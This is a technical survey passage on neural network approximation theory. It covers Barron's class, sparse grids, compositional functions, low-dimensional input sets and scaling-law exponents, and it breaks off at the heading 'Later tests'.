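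p(x) = cos x₁ · cos x₂ · … · cos x_d,

q(x) = g(x₁) · g(x₂) · … · g(x_d), where g(z) = (3/(2√2)) · (cos z − (cos 3z)/3).

The first function, p, is a sum of 2^d waves, each with strength 2^(−d) and frequency √d, so C_p = √d. The strengths of the waves in g add up to √2, so those in q add up to 2^(d/2), and C_q is at least √d · 2^(d/2). For d = 100, C_p is 10 and C_q is more than 10^16.

Barron's class thus meets the stricter standard for breaking the curse only if C_f grows no faster than a power of d. Barron gave many examples where C_f grows like √d or d, and showed that translating, scaling and adding functions in the class keeps them in it. Since engineers often build functions in these ways, Barron suggested that the class might suit many practical problems. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that a particular target, such as an image classifier, has a moderate C_f.

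If all derivatives of f up to some order above 1 + d/2 are square-integrable, C_f is finite, but it can still be exponentially large in d.

### The sharp rate for ReLU networks

A function with finite C_f must have a continuous gradient, as *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) points out. Barron's original class therefore excludes even a single ReLU neuron, which has a corner. More recent work uses weighted averages of ReLU neurons, with signs allowed and each neuron's incoming weights and constant term scaled to a vector of length 1. On this version of the class, Mao and Xu cite a theorem of Siegel and Xu that networks with one hidden layer reach the rate

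1/2 + 3/(2d).

This is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, if the absolute values of the output weights have a bounded sum.

A rough calculation suggests where the extra 3/(2d) comes from. A neuron's direction and offset together form a point in a d-dimensional set. We can divide this set into n groups of similar neurons, each with diameter h of about n^(−1/d), and sample from each group separately. Except at inputs near their corners, two neurons in the same group differ by an almost linear function of their weights. If we correct for the linear part, the remaining difference is of order h on a strip of width h near the corners. Its mean square is of order h³, so its root mean square is of order h^(3/2), or n^(−3/(2d)). Sampling then contributes the usual factor n^(−1/2).

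The sum 1/2 + 3/(2d) equals (d + 3)/(2d), which is the classical rate r/d with

r = (d + 3)/2.

The rate is therefore what we would expect from a class whose number of bounded derivatives grows with d. For d = 20 the exponent is 0.575, the same as for 11.5 derivatives, and for d = 100 it is 0.515, the same as for 51.5. Mao and Xu add that the metric entropy matches too. On functions with (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives, networks with fixed hidden neurons also reach this rate, and their output weights can be found by solving a linear system. Functions in the ReLU version of Barron's class may have far fewer derivatives, and for those it helps to choose the neurons to suit the target.

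Wang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU Neural Networks on Critical Besov Classes*, makes the growth of smoothness with dimension explicit. These Besov classes have 1 + d/p derivatives, where p is between 0 and 1 and smoothness is measured by averaging p-th powers. With fewer derivatives, some functions in the class would need arbitrarily large output weights. Up to logarithms, Wang's rate for the mean-square error is the smaller of

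1/2 + 3/(2(d − 1)) and 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/p)/d.

As p approaches 1, the second formula approaches 1/2 + 3/(2d). Smaller p allows sharper local features and gives a slightly faster rate, until the (d − 1)-dimensional set of directions limits the rate. For d = 20, the exponent ranges only from 0.575 to 0.579, although the class requires more than 21 derivatives.

All these networks have one hidden layer, so Barron's class gives no argument for depth. The theorems also leave open how to find the neurons. Barron showed that one can add them one at a time without losing the rate, but knew of no algorithm proved to do so in polynomial time. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) lets the number of hidden units grow without bound and penalises the output weights, which makes the training problem convex. But each step must still find the best new neuron, which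 is a non-convex problem. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee and left open whether one exists.

### Mixed smoothness and sparse grids

The ordinary smoothness class with r = 2 bounds derivatives up to total order two. A Korobov class also bounds mixed derivatives of order up to two in each variable. In two dimensions this adds three derivatives, the highest of which is ∂⁴f/∂x₁²∂x₂². In d dimensions the highest order is 2d, so the smoothness again grows with the dimension.

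Sparse grids use these extra derivatives. In one variable, we can approximate f by a wide tent at 1/2, then add narrower tents at 1/4 and 3/4 to correct the error, then four more, and so on. In d variables, each building block is a product of d tents, one per coordinate. Each tent has its own level, which is 1 for the widest, 2 for the next widest, and so on. If the levels add up to s, the coefficient of the product is at most 2^(−d) · 4^(−s) for functions whose highest mixed derivative is at most 1. A full grid keeps every product whose individual levels are at most n. Most of these products are narrow in several coordinates at once and therefore have very small coefficients, so a sparse grid keeps only the products whose levels add up to at most n + d − 1.

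Montanelli and Du turned sparse grids into ReLU networks. Each product of tents becomes a small network that multiplies its factors in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, through about log₂ d rounds. The complete network reaches a uniform error of ε with a number of units of order

ε^(−1/2) · (log₂(1/ε))^(3(d−1)/2 + 1) · (d − 1).

A full grid needs about ε^(−d/2) points.

The logarithmic factor can still be very large, for example when d = 10. Montanelli and Du's functions are zero on the boundary of the cube, and their highest mixed derivative is at most 1. Integrating twice in each variable shows that no such function exceeds 8^(−d), which is about 10^(−9) for d = 10. A network that always outputs zero therefore has an error of at most 8^(−10), so a meaningful target must be smaller, say one hundredth of that. At that accuracy, the factor ε^(−1/2) is about 3 × 10^5 and the logarithmic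 factor is about 5 × 10^22.

The formula omits constants, and a direct count is much lower. Adding up the coefficient bounds for the terms left out of the grid shows that, for ten variables, a sparse grid with n = 14 is accurate enough and has about 5.75 billion products of tents. By the same calculation, a full grid needs about 10^24, while a function of one variable needs 15 tents for the same relative accuracy. Ten variables are still hard to handle even with a sparse grid, and Barron had already remarked in 1993 that the logarithmic factor rules out practical use in about ten or more dimensions.

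### Constants, faster rates and real targets

Dũng, Nguyen and Thao (2021), in *Computation complexity of deep ReLU neural networks in high-dimensional approximation*, worked out how network size depends on d for a related class, functions with bounded mixed differences and a smoothness α of at most 1 in each variable. The explicit factor in their bound shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. This alone does not rule out a curse of dimensionality, because functions in the class never exceed 2^(−αd), which also shrinks with d. For d = 20 and α = 1, the factor is of order 10^(−10). But if we ask for an error of one hundredth of the maximum size of 2^(−20), the logarithm in the bound, raised to the 39th power, contributes more than 10^49.

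Deep networks can double the rate here, as they can on the smoothness class. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Some Super-Approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions*, combined sparse grids with bit extraction. For functions with r ≥ 2 derivatives in each variable, networks of width w and depth L reach a mean-square error of about

(w · L)^(−2r),

up to logarithms. With r = 2 and fixed width, the error falls like W^(−4) instead of the W^(−2) of sparse grids. Li and Zhang also proved that no ReLU network can have a larger exponent. They conclude that the expressive power of networks is "largely unaffected by the curse of dimensionality", which is true of the exponent but hardly of the rest of the bound. For r = 2 and d = 10, the explicit constant is about 10^121, and the logarithms of the width and the depth each appear to the 88th power. None of these bounds is polynomial in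 d.

On the other hand, there is better evidence that real targets have mixed smoothness than that they belong to Barron's class. Dũng and colleagues cite Harry Yserentant's proof that solutions of the electronic Schrödinger equation, which describes the electrons in atoms and molecules, have a certain mixed smoothness. Some pricing problems in finance also have mixed smoothness after integrating out a single well-chosen variable.

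Montanelli and Du point out as a weakness that the target must line up with the coordinate axes. The wave sin(10x₁) has a second derivative of at most 100, and its mixed derivatives are all zero. If the same wave runs along the diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube, its mixed derivative of order 20 reaches 10^10. Barron's C_f is 10 in both cases, because it depends only on the length of ω.

### Bandlimited and anisotropic functions

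A bandlimited function has no waves above a fixed frequency. Montanelli, Yang and Du (2019), in *Deep ReLU networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for generalized bandlimited functions*, studied a wider class of the form

f(x) = ∫ F(ω) K(ω·x) dω,

where K is an analytic function of one variable and F is zero whenever a coordinate of ω exceeds M in absolute value. Their networks reach a root-mean-square error of ε with about ε^(−2) · (log₂(1/ε))² units and a depth of about (log₂(1/ε))². The proof samples values of ω at random, as Barron's does, and then uses approximate multiplication to compute K for each one.

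When K is an ordinary wave, depth does not improve the rate. No frequency exceeds M√d, so C_f is at most M√d · ∫|F|, and Barron's theorem already gives the rate 1/2 with one hidden layer. The constant can again be exponential in d, because limiting the band doesn't by itself keep ∫|F| small. If the integral of |F|² is 1, ∫|F| can be as large as (2M)^(d/2), which is 2^50 for M = 1 and d = 100.

Anisotropic classes allow a different number of bounded derivatives, r_i, in each variable. A grid can then be coarse in the smooth directions. With spacing ε^(1/r_i) along coordinate i, the number of cells is of order ε^(−s), where

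s = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_d.

If every r_i equals r, s is the familiar d/r. With 100 variables and two derivatives in each, s is 50. If only ten variables have two derivatives and the other 90 have 90 each, s is 6, and halving the error multiplies the number of cells by 64 instead of 2^50.

Taiji Suzuki proved in 2018 that deep ReLU networks reach the rate r on Besov classes of mixed smoothness, up to powers of log W that grow with d. In 2021 Suzuki and Atsushi Nitanda proved that they reach the rate 1/s on anisotropic Besov classes. This rate is free of the dimension only if s stays bounded as d grows, and a bounded s doesn't make the constant polynomial in d. The benefit is clearest for a target that ignores some of its inputs, since a variable with no effect adds nothing to s. For a real target, the values of r_i are usually unknown.

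## Do deep networks escape the curse when the target is built from simple parts?

The anisotropic classes have small exponents when most variables hardly matter. In a compositional function every variable can matter, but the function is built by nesting smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. A deep network can nest small networks in the same way. Most of this theory comes from Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and their co-authors, who started with functions nested in a binary tree.

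### A tree of two-variable functions

With eight inputs, the tree is

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The parts are arranged like a knockout tournament. In each round, each part h_i combines a pair of numbers into one. Reducing eight inputs to a single number takes three rounds and seven parts, and d inputs always take d − 1 parts.

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, announced that deep networks can approximate compositional functions with exponentially fewer weights than shallow ones. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, gave the theorem for trees. Suppose every part has r bounded derivatives, and take a network with the same tree, in which a small network with one hidden layer replaces each part. It reaches a uniform error of ε with a number of weights of order

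(d − 1) · ε^(−2/r).

To approximate a generic function of d variables with r bounded derivatives to within error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−d/r) weights. With d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10^8 weights, compared with 7 × 10² = 700 for a deep network when the target is a binary tree of two-input functions. With 16 inputs, the generic function needs 10^16 weights and the tree needs 1,500.

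The theorem is for smooth units, but the same paper has a ReLU version for Lipschitz parts, which is the case r = 1. For larger r, we can use Yarotsky's networks at the nodes, since each part is a two-variable approximation problem. This adds a factor of ln(1/ε). Very deep nodes that use the double rate would lower the count to about (d − 1) · ε^(−1/r).

### Following the error up the tree

The proof approximates each part h by a small network P with a uniform error of at most δ, then connects these networks in the shape of the tree. Consider one node. Its true inputs are u and v, but the networks below it deliver slightly wrong values u′ and v′. By the triangle inequality,

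|h(u, v) − P(u′, v′)| ≤ |h(u, v) − h(u′, v′)| + |h(u′, v′) − P(u′, v′)|.

The last term is at most δ, because P is close to h everywhere. The other term on the right is the change in h itself when its inputs are slightly off. If shifting both inputs by at most t changes h by at most K · t, the error E_k after k rounds satisfies

E_k ≤ K · E_{k−1} + δ, with E₀ = 0.

Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, proved the theorem with one such step, and later papers use the same induction for more general graphs. If the parts take and return numbers between 0 and 1, u′ may fall slightly outside that range, where P could be far from h. Two ReLU units fix this by computing σ(z) − σ(z − 1), which limits z to the range from 0 to 1 and never increases the error.

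For K = 1, every round adds δ, so the error at the top is δ · log₂ d. Eight inputs take three rounds, so for ε = 0.1 each part must be accurate to within 1/30, which raises the count from 700 to 6,300. Comparing tables of stored values avoids hidden constants. For an error of 0.1, a generic Lipschitz function of eight variables requires 5^8 = 390,625 values, while the tree requires seven tables of 15 × 15 values, or 1,575 in total.

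The argument needs the uniform error at every node. The outputs of the lower parts may fall in a small region of the square, where a network P can be badly wrong even if its mean-square error over the whole square is small. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, conclude that the theory of deep approximation has to use the uniform error, and that the usual decomposition of a trained network's error no longer works. The second conclusion seems too strong, because a uniform bound for the whole tree is also a mean-square bound, so it still bounds the approximation error in that decomposition.

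### When the parts are steep

In the class that Poggio and colleagues use, K is at most 1 because the largest absolute values of a part and all its derivatives must add up to at most 1. In the ordinary smoothness class, each partial derivative can reach 1 separately, so K can be 2. With K = 2, the error more than doubles in each round and reaches (2^k − 1) · δ after k rounds.

A balanced tree can tolerate this because it has only log₂ d rounds, so the error at the top is (d − 1) · δ. A chain also uses d − 1 parts but takes d − 1 rounds, because h₁ takes x₁ and x₂, h₂ takes the output of h₁ and x₃, and so on. The table shows the effect for d = 64, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, with 1/δ² weights for each part.

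| Shape | Rounds | K | Error at the top | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 6 | 1 | 6δ | about 2 × 10^5 |
| Balanced tree | 6 | 2 | 63δ | about 3 × 10^7 |
| Chain | 63 | 1 | 63δ | about 3 × 10^7 |
| Chain | 63 | 2 | about 9 × 10^18 δ | about 5 × 10^41 |

All four cases have the same exponent of ε, so they all meet the weakest standard for breaking the curse. The steep chain fails the stricter one because its constant grows exponentially with d. A tighter proof wouldn't remove that growth. Parts like the tent map double a small error at every step, so an early part has to be extremely accurate.

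Some parts can be approximated this accurately without a much larger network. With Yarotsky's multiplication, for example, a chain of sums and products needs only about 32 more sawtooths per square to reduce the error by a factor of 2^63. Steep chains require very large networks when the parts are generic Lipschitz functions, because the size needed to approximate each part to within δ grows like a power of 1/δ.

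Poggio and colleagues also extend the theorem from trees to any graph without loops, in which several parts may reuse the same output. If part v has d_v inputs and r_v bounded derivatives, the number of weights is of order

Σ_v ε^(−d_v/r_v),

so the part with the largest ratio d_v/r_v determines the rate. Their example |x² − y²| is a Lipschitz function of two variables, which would ordinarily take ε^(−2) weights. As a polynomial followed by the one-variable function |t|, it takes only ε^(−1). Deep ReLU networks do better still, with only about ln(1/ε) units, since both steps are cheap for them.

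### Does a shallow network need 10^8 weights?

The theorem gives an upper bound for the deep network, and its proof is sound. Proving an exponential advantage over shallow networks also requires a lower bound for shallow networks on the same tree-structured targets. The sources prove much less about this lower bound than their abstracts suggest.

Poggio and colleagues call ε^(−d/r) the best possible number of units for a shallow network, but the result they rely on is about the whole smoothness class. Tree-structured functions are a small part of that class and could all be easy to approximate. They say only that it "seems natural to assume" an exponential lower bound for these functions, since a shallow network cannot exploit the tree. They acknowledge that no proof exists for one of their main examples, a polynomial raised to the power 1,024. They do prove a lower bound for one kind of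 composition, but it is only about (d − 1) · log₂(1/ε) units, or 23 for d = 8 and ε = 0.1. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, nevertheless restate ε^(−d/r) as the best possible for compositional targets.

The Borsuk–Ulam and VC arguments that prove the bound for the general class cannot prove it for gentle trees, because both require a class with exponentially many bumps whose signs vary independently. But d − 1 parts describe a tree completely, and storing each part takes on the order of δ^(−2/r) bits, so the class is far too small to contain that many bumps. A proof for gentle trees has to use some specific weakness of a single hidden layer.

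Eldan and Shamir proved that shallow networks need exponentially many units in the dimension to approximate a nearly radial function that a small deeper network can represent. Their function is close to a tree that adds up squares in pairs and then applies a one-variable function to the total, but the proof relies on a steep target and heavy-tailed inputs. If every part has K ≤ 1, the whole tree has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the theorem of Hsu and colleagues rules out an exponential gap at any fixed mean-square error when the inputs are uniform on the cube. The 10^8 figure is therefore a general guarantee for shallow networks, and nobody has shown that tree-structured targets require it.

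### From trees to everything a computer can compute

In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, Poggio and Fraser (2024) call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts that each take at most a fixed number of inputs, and the number of parts is at most polynomial in d. The limit on the number of parts is essential because polynomials, which are built from two-input sums and products, can approximate any continuous function. Without it, almost any function would qualify.

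That limit is not enough, though, because the definition doesn't require smoothness. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, every continuous function on the cube is a composition of 4d² + 4d parts with one or two inputs each (288 parts for d = 8), so the definition, taken literally, covers all of them. These parts are too irregular to approximate efficiently, so compositional sparsity helps only if the parts are also regular enough, as they are in the tree theorem.

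Poggio and Fraser make the much stronger claim that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, and that a deep network of suitable architecture can therefore approximate it without the curse. If the function's inputs are real numbers, the claim also requires it to be Lipschitz. A function is efficiently computable if some program computes it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

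Poggio (2023), in *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, had made the claim a year earlier. Two years later Poggio (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, conceded that some of the earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading" and restated them with proofs. Danhofer and colleagues, who call the claim a conjecture, prove it for functions of bits in three steps:

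1. A program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with on the order of T · log T gates.
2. A gate with many inputs becomes a tree of two-input gates. For example, eleven two-input ANDs replace an AND with twelve inputs.
3. The resulting circuit is a graph without loops whose parts have at most two inputs, and it has polynomially many of them.

Turning the circuit into a ReLU network is easy. If x and y are 0 or 1, then AND is σ(x + y − 1), OR is 1 − σ(1 − x − y), and NOT is 1 − x. The network needs at most one unit per gate, plus units that carry values through intermediate layers.

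The gates are exact, so no errors build up, which matters because the graph may be very tall. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a general error bound of L · K^(L−1) · ε for a composition of L steps, each with error ε and Lipschitz constant at most K. For L = 100 and K = 2, the bound is about 6 × 10^31 · ε. Exact gates avoid this factor, which remains inside the constant when Poggio and Fraser apply the graph theorem directly to efficiently computable functions.

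The same 2025 paper handles real numbers by fixing the number of binary digits in the input and output. Its network receives the digits of the rounded input. A ReLU network that had to extract those digits from the unrounded input x would get some of them wrong in thin strips where the digits change.

With these details, the claim is true, but it nearly restates its premise. A short computation can be converted into a small circuit, which can be converted into a small network. Neither step uses the smoothness of the target or the approximation rates of the tree theorem. One useful consequence is that no fast program can compute a function if every network that approximates it must be exponentially large. This applies to the hardest functions in the smoothness class.

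### Knowing that the structure exists

The proof starts from a program for the target. Training usually starts with only samples of the target, and the theorem doesn't show how to get the program, the graph or the weights from them. Poggio and Fraser acknowledge that a function usually has several sparse representations, that the network has to match one of them, and that whether training can achieve this "is an open question". They suggest that discovering the graph may be the main challenge in machine learning.

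Using a network large enough to contain many possible graphs helps only partly. Poggio and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the network's graph only needs to contain the target's graph, but training then has to set all the weights in the larger network.

Danhofer and colleagues go further and explain why no general method can exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. In 1986 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that, under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples, even if it may express its answer in another form, such as a neural network. The hard cases are functions with a secret key. Such a function can be computed quickly with the key, so a small network for it exists. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, and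 an algorithm that learned to predict them would break the code.

This result undercuts part of the most recent version of the theory. In *Sparse Compositionality and Efficiently Computable Intelligence*, Poggio (2026) argues that gradient-based training avoids the curse because the number of weights is not exponential. But networks for secret-key functions are just as small, so a small number of weights cannot explain why training works. Poggio adds that finding the sparse structure often requires a much larger, dense network during training.

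Poggio also predicts that it should be possible to remove most of the weights in the fully connected layers of language models with little loss of accuracy. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network exists. A trained network could compute the same function with dense weights.

Learning becomes much easier if the data include the intermediate results. A two-input gate has only four possible inputs, so four examples can determine it. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps. They also cite guarantees for narrower classes, including sample rates that depend on the number of inputs to each part and proofs that gradient descent can learn certain hierarchical targets.

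### Why would natural tasks be compositional?

Efficient computability does not explain why recognising an animal in a photograph should involve only a moderate number of smooth, slowly varying parts. Poggio and his co-authors have changed their explanation of this several times.

In 2016 Mhaskar and Poggio observed that nearby patches of an image tend to be correlated at every scale, and that objects consist of parts that are objects themselves. They also argued that a visual algorithm should be scalable, meaning that a larger image requires only more copies of the same small blocks. This leads to layers of identical blocks with few inputs, much like a convolutional network (a network whose units each look at a small patch). But the fact that we would like an algorithm to be scalable doesn't imply that every visual task has a scalable algorithm.

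A related argument is based on physics, where interactions are mostly local and many phenomena have a local description at each of a series of scales. Poggio and colleagues considered this argument in 2017 and judged it "unsatisfactory and unlikely to provide the answer", because locality by itself hardly restricts what a process can compute. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid is updated using only its own state and those of its neighbours, yet the game can simulate any computer. They also warned against calling images compositional, because compositionality is a property of the function we want to compute from an image, and one image can be the input to both compositional and non-compositional functions.

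They conjectured instead that compositionality comes from the brain. A neuron cannot collect signals from an entire image, so the cortex must work in stages, with local connections at each stage. Algorithms that work this way were good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution, and our language and the questions we ask reflect the same structure. On this view, deep networks do well on common tasks because people choose tasks that suit brains wired this way.

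The conjecture is hard to test. It is plausible for language and for naming objects in photographs, but much less so for predicting protein structures, which deep networks also do well, because the wiring of the human cortex has no influence on how proteins fold. Poggio's 2026 paper is also more cautious about the brain, leaving open whether all brain functions are efficiently computable and suggesting that emotions and drives may not be.

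Some experimental evidence supports local structure. Poggio and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without the usual sharing of weights across patches. Both versions clearly outperformed fully connected networks, so the researchers attribute most of the advantage to local connections. This shows that local connections suit photographs, but not that the target is a composition of smooth parts.

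*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) modelled data with simple grammars, in which large features consist of smaller ones. The theory predicted an abrupt transition in how diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step) compose an output, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. This is better evidence because the prediction was derived from the hierarchy. However, the evidence concerns the structure of the data, and by the 2017 argument a task on compositional data need not be compositional.

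Danhofer and colleagues discuss two alternative explanations. One is that the target depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Such a function is itself compositional, since a network can compute each sum two terms at a time and then apply a single function to the results. The other is that the inputs lie near a low-dimensional set. This assumption restricts the inputs rather than the target, and Danhofer and colleagues think a full explanation may need both kinds of assumption.

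## Does it help when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional set?

A network only has to be accurate on inputs that can occur. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but almost every random setting of those pixels looks like static. Actual digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and stroke width. If the inputs lie on or near a set whose intrinsic dimension k is much smaller than d, k can replace d in the approximation rate, even when the target is not a composition of simple parts.

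### Two definitions of intrinsic dimension

A smooth manifold of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space when we zoom in far enough. A circle has dimension 1 and the surface of a ball has dimension 2, however many coordinates we use to describe their points. To prove results about a manifold, we cover it with patches, each with its own k coordinates. A manifold that bends sharply or nearly touches itself needs many patches.

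The Minkowski dimension doesn't require smoothness. A set has Minkowski dimension k if the number of boxes of side γ needed to cover it grows like γ^(−k) as γ shrinks. Covering the Koch curve, a jagged fractal in the plane, takes four times as many boxes when they are a third as wide, so k = ln 4/ln 3, or about 1.26. For a smooth manifold, the Minkowski dimension equals the manifold's usual dimension.

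Both definitions describe the set only at very small scales. A smooth curve that passes through all 2^d corners of the unit cube has dimension 1, but a box with sides shorter than 1 contains at most one corner, so covering the curve takes at least 2^d such boxes. A low intrinsic dimension therefore improves the exponent of ε, but the constant can still be large.

### Bumps only where the data are

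Yarotsky's network for smooth functions has a bump and a Taylor polynomial at every grid point of the cube. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, keep only the boxes that meet the set of possible inputs. With boxes of side about ε^(1/r), there are on the order of ε^(−k/r) of them. The network reaches a uniform error of ε on the set with

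C · ε^(−k/r)

weights, so the approximation rate is r/k. Away from the set, its output can be anything.

Neighbouring bumps overlap, and in high dimensions a box has many neighbours whose errors could add up. The proof sorts the boxes into groups so that boxes in the same group are at least γ apart. The network adds the local approximations within each group, then takes the largest of the group totals. At any input, at most one term in each group is nonzero, so the final error is about as large as the largest local error. The number of layers grows in proportion to d but does not depend on ε.

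C also depends on the number of pixels, d. For fixed k and r, the explicit bound is polynomial in d, with a leading factor of d^(k+r+1), which is about 10^43 for d = 784, k = 13 and r = 1. C also contains the largest value of γ^k times the number of boxes. For the curve through the corners, this value is at least of order 2^d.

Estimates of k for real images vary considerably. Nakada and Imaizumi applied three standard estimators to 30,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and obtained 13, 29 and 37 for MNIST and 9, 26 and 28 for CIFAR-10. For a Lipschitz target on MNIST, halving the error would multiply the number of weights by about 8,000 if k = 13 and by 137 billion if k = 37. Both factors are far smaller than 2^784, but only the lower estimate of k makes the theorem's rate look practical.

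### Few features instead of few directions

Even when the inputs fill the whole cube, the target function may depend on only a few features of them. Petersen and Voigtlaender study classifiers of the form f(x) = g(τ(x)), where a smooth map τ turns the d inputs into a few features and g assigns a class based on those features alone. For general classifiers whose boundaries have r bounded derivatives, reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2(d−1)/r) weights. For classifiers of the form g(τ(x)), the rate depends on the number of features and not on d.

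This can only work if τ is easy to approximate. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when x_d > b(x₁, …, x_{d−1}) and 0 otherwise, where b has r bounded derivatives. Then τ(x) = x_d − b(x₁, …, x_{d−1}) is a single feature, and g outputs 1 when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every classifier of this kind can be written this way, but τ is as hard to approximate as b. The assumption saves weights when the features, such as the average brightness of a few regions, are much simpler than a generic smooth function.

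### Thin sets inside compositions

Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combine low-dimensional inputs with compositional targets. They begin with one smooth function on a set of dimension k. A fully connected network with width of order w and depth of order L · (1 + √(ln L/ln w)) reaches a uniform error of order

(w · L)^(−2r/k)

on the set. At fixed width this is the double rate with k in place of d, up to a logarithmic factor.

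The hard part is looking up the right Taylor coefficients. A grid with ten divisions per side in 20 dimensions has 10^20 cells, of which a two-dimensional set might meet a few hundred. On the full cube, a network can number the cells row by row and use bit extraction to find the entry for each one, but the few hundred occupied cells have no such simple numbering. Nakada and Imaizumi put the coefficients directly into the weights of a very wide, sparse network. Nagler and Langer instead prove a memorisation theorem, which works much like a lookup table:

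1. A linear map sends each occupied grid point to a number between 0 and 1, keeping these numbers apart.
2. A piecewise-linear function turns that number into two long codes, which hold the digits of several nearby numbers together with the value stored for each.
3. The network decodes the entries, compares each stored number with the one it started from, and outputs the stored value where they match.

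Up to logarithms, a network with about w²L weights can memorise w²L² points in this way.

Their result removes logarithmic factors from earlier bounds, and these factors can matter a lot. With ten variables and r = 1, a typical earlier guarantee for learning from m samples was of order m^(−1/6) · (ln m)^4, which gets worse with more data until m exceeds ten billion. One logarithmic factor cannot be removed, however. Nagler and Langer prove that any family of functions that works for every set of dimension k has a metric entropy of at least order ε^(−k/r) · ln(1/ε), whereas a family designed for one known set can have metric entropy of order ε^(−k/r). The extra factor roughly corresponds to the information needed to record where the set is.

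The combined theorem covers compositional targets whose parts each have either few inputs or many inputs that lie on a low-dimensional set. A part with 100 inputs counts as five-dimensional if all of them are Lipschitz functions of five-dimensional data, because a Lipschitz map cannot raise the Minkowski dimension. As in the tree theorem, the part with the largest ratio k/r determines the rate.

Approximating the lower parts introduces small errors, which can push the inputs of the next part off its low-dimensional set. The proof still works because it counts boxes only at the scale ε^(1/r), where a slightly thickened set is indistinguishable from the original. The same argument covers noisy data, even though they strictly have dimension d.

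The constants are less encouraging. To approximate a composition with ℓ levels to within ε, each part must be accurate to within ε/(ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ), where C bounds the parts and their derivatives. For ten levels and C = 1, that tolerance is ε/10,240. Nagler and Langer don't calculate the constants for a single part, but they say these typically grow exponentially with the dimension.

### The exponents of trained networks

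When data are plentiful, the test loss of trained networks often falls like W^(−α) over a wide range of sizes, where W is the number of adjustable weights. This pattern is called a neural scaling law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that α is about 4/k when the data lie near a k-dimensional set. A network with W weights can divide such a set into about W regions, each of width h = W^(−1/k). A ReLU network is linear on each region, so it misses a smooth target by about h², and its mean squared error is of order h⁴, or W^(−4/k). The same exponent holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, after subtracting the part that no model can remove.

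The exponent 4/k is the ordinary rate r/k with r = 2, doubled because the loss squares the error. A deep network can have far more than W linear pieces, but Sharma and Kaplan assume that it cannot adjust them independently. The double-rate constructions achieve a smaller error with the same number of weights, and would give 8/k. Sharma and Kaplan also expect α to exceed 4/k when the target has special structure.

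They tested the proposal by training small networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 active inputs. To measure k, they recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of the trained networks and compared each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a k-dimensional set, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−k). The best straight-line fits were close to k = 4.08/α for cross-entropy and k = 3.9/α + 0.7 for squared error.

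The fit is worse with the number of active inputs than with the measured k. For example, one teacher with 17 active inputs had a measured k of 13.3 and a 4/α of 13.0. Sharma and Kaplan suspect that the estimates are too low and that random teachers don't make full use of their inputs.

Another experiment used sums of teachers with separate inputs. For the sum of two three-input teachers, the measured dimension was 5.5 but 4/α was only 2.5. For three such teachers, the figures were 7.3 and 2.7. In both cases 4/α was close to 3, the input dimension of one teacher, which is what we'd expect if the network learns each teacher separately. So k alone doesn't determine α, even for a compositional target this simple.

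The journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), reports the following results for real data, converted here from 4/α to α.

| Data | Measured k | Predicted α = 4/k | Observed α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17.0 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| MNIST digits | 9.4 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 9.9 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| SVHN house numbers | 11.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
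| Text (GPT-2) | over 90 | below 0.044 | 0.076 |

Three of the four image collections agree well with the prediction, but the evidence is weak. The CIFAR-10 networks had between about 5,400 and 70,000 weights, a narrow range for fitting a power law, and they overfitted. Using the training loss instead of the test loss changes 4/α from 17.8 to 14.2. The power laws for the other three collections were even less clear. For text, the prediction holds only as a lower bound on α, and the estimator is unreliable above about k = 20.

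### Later tests

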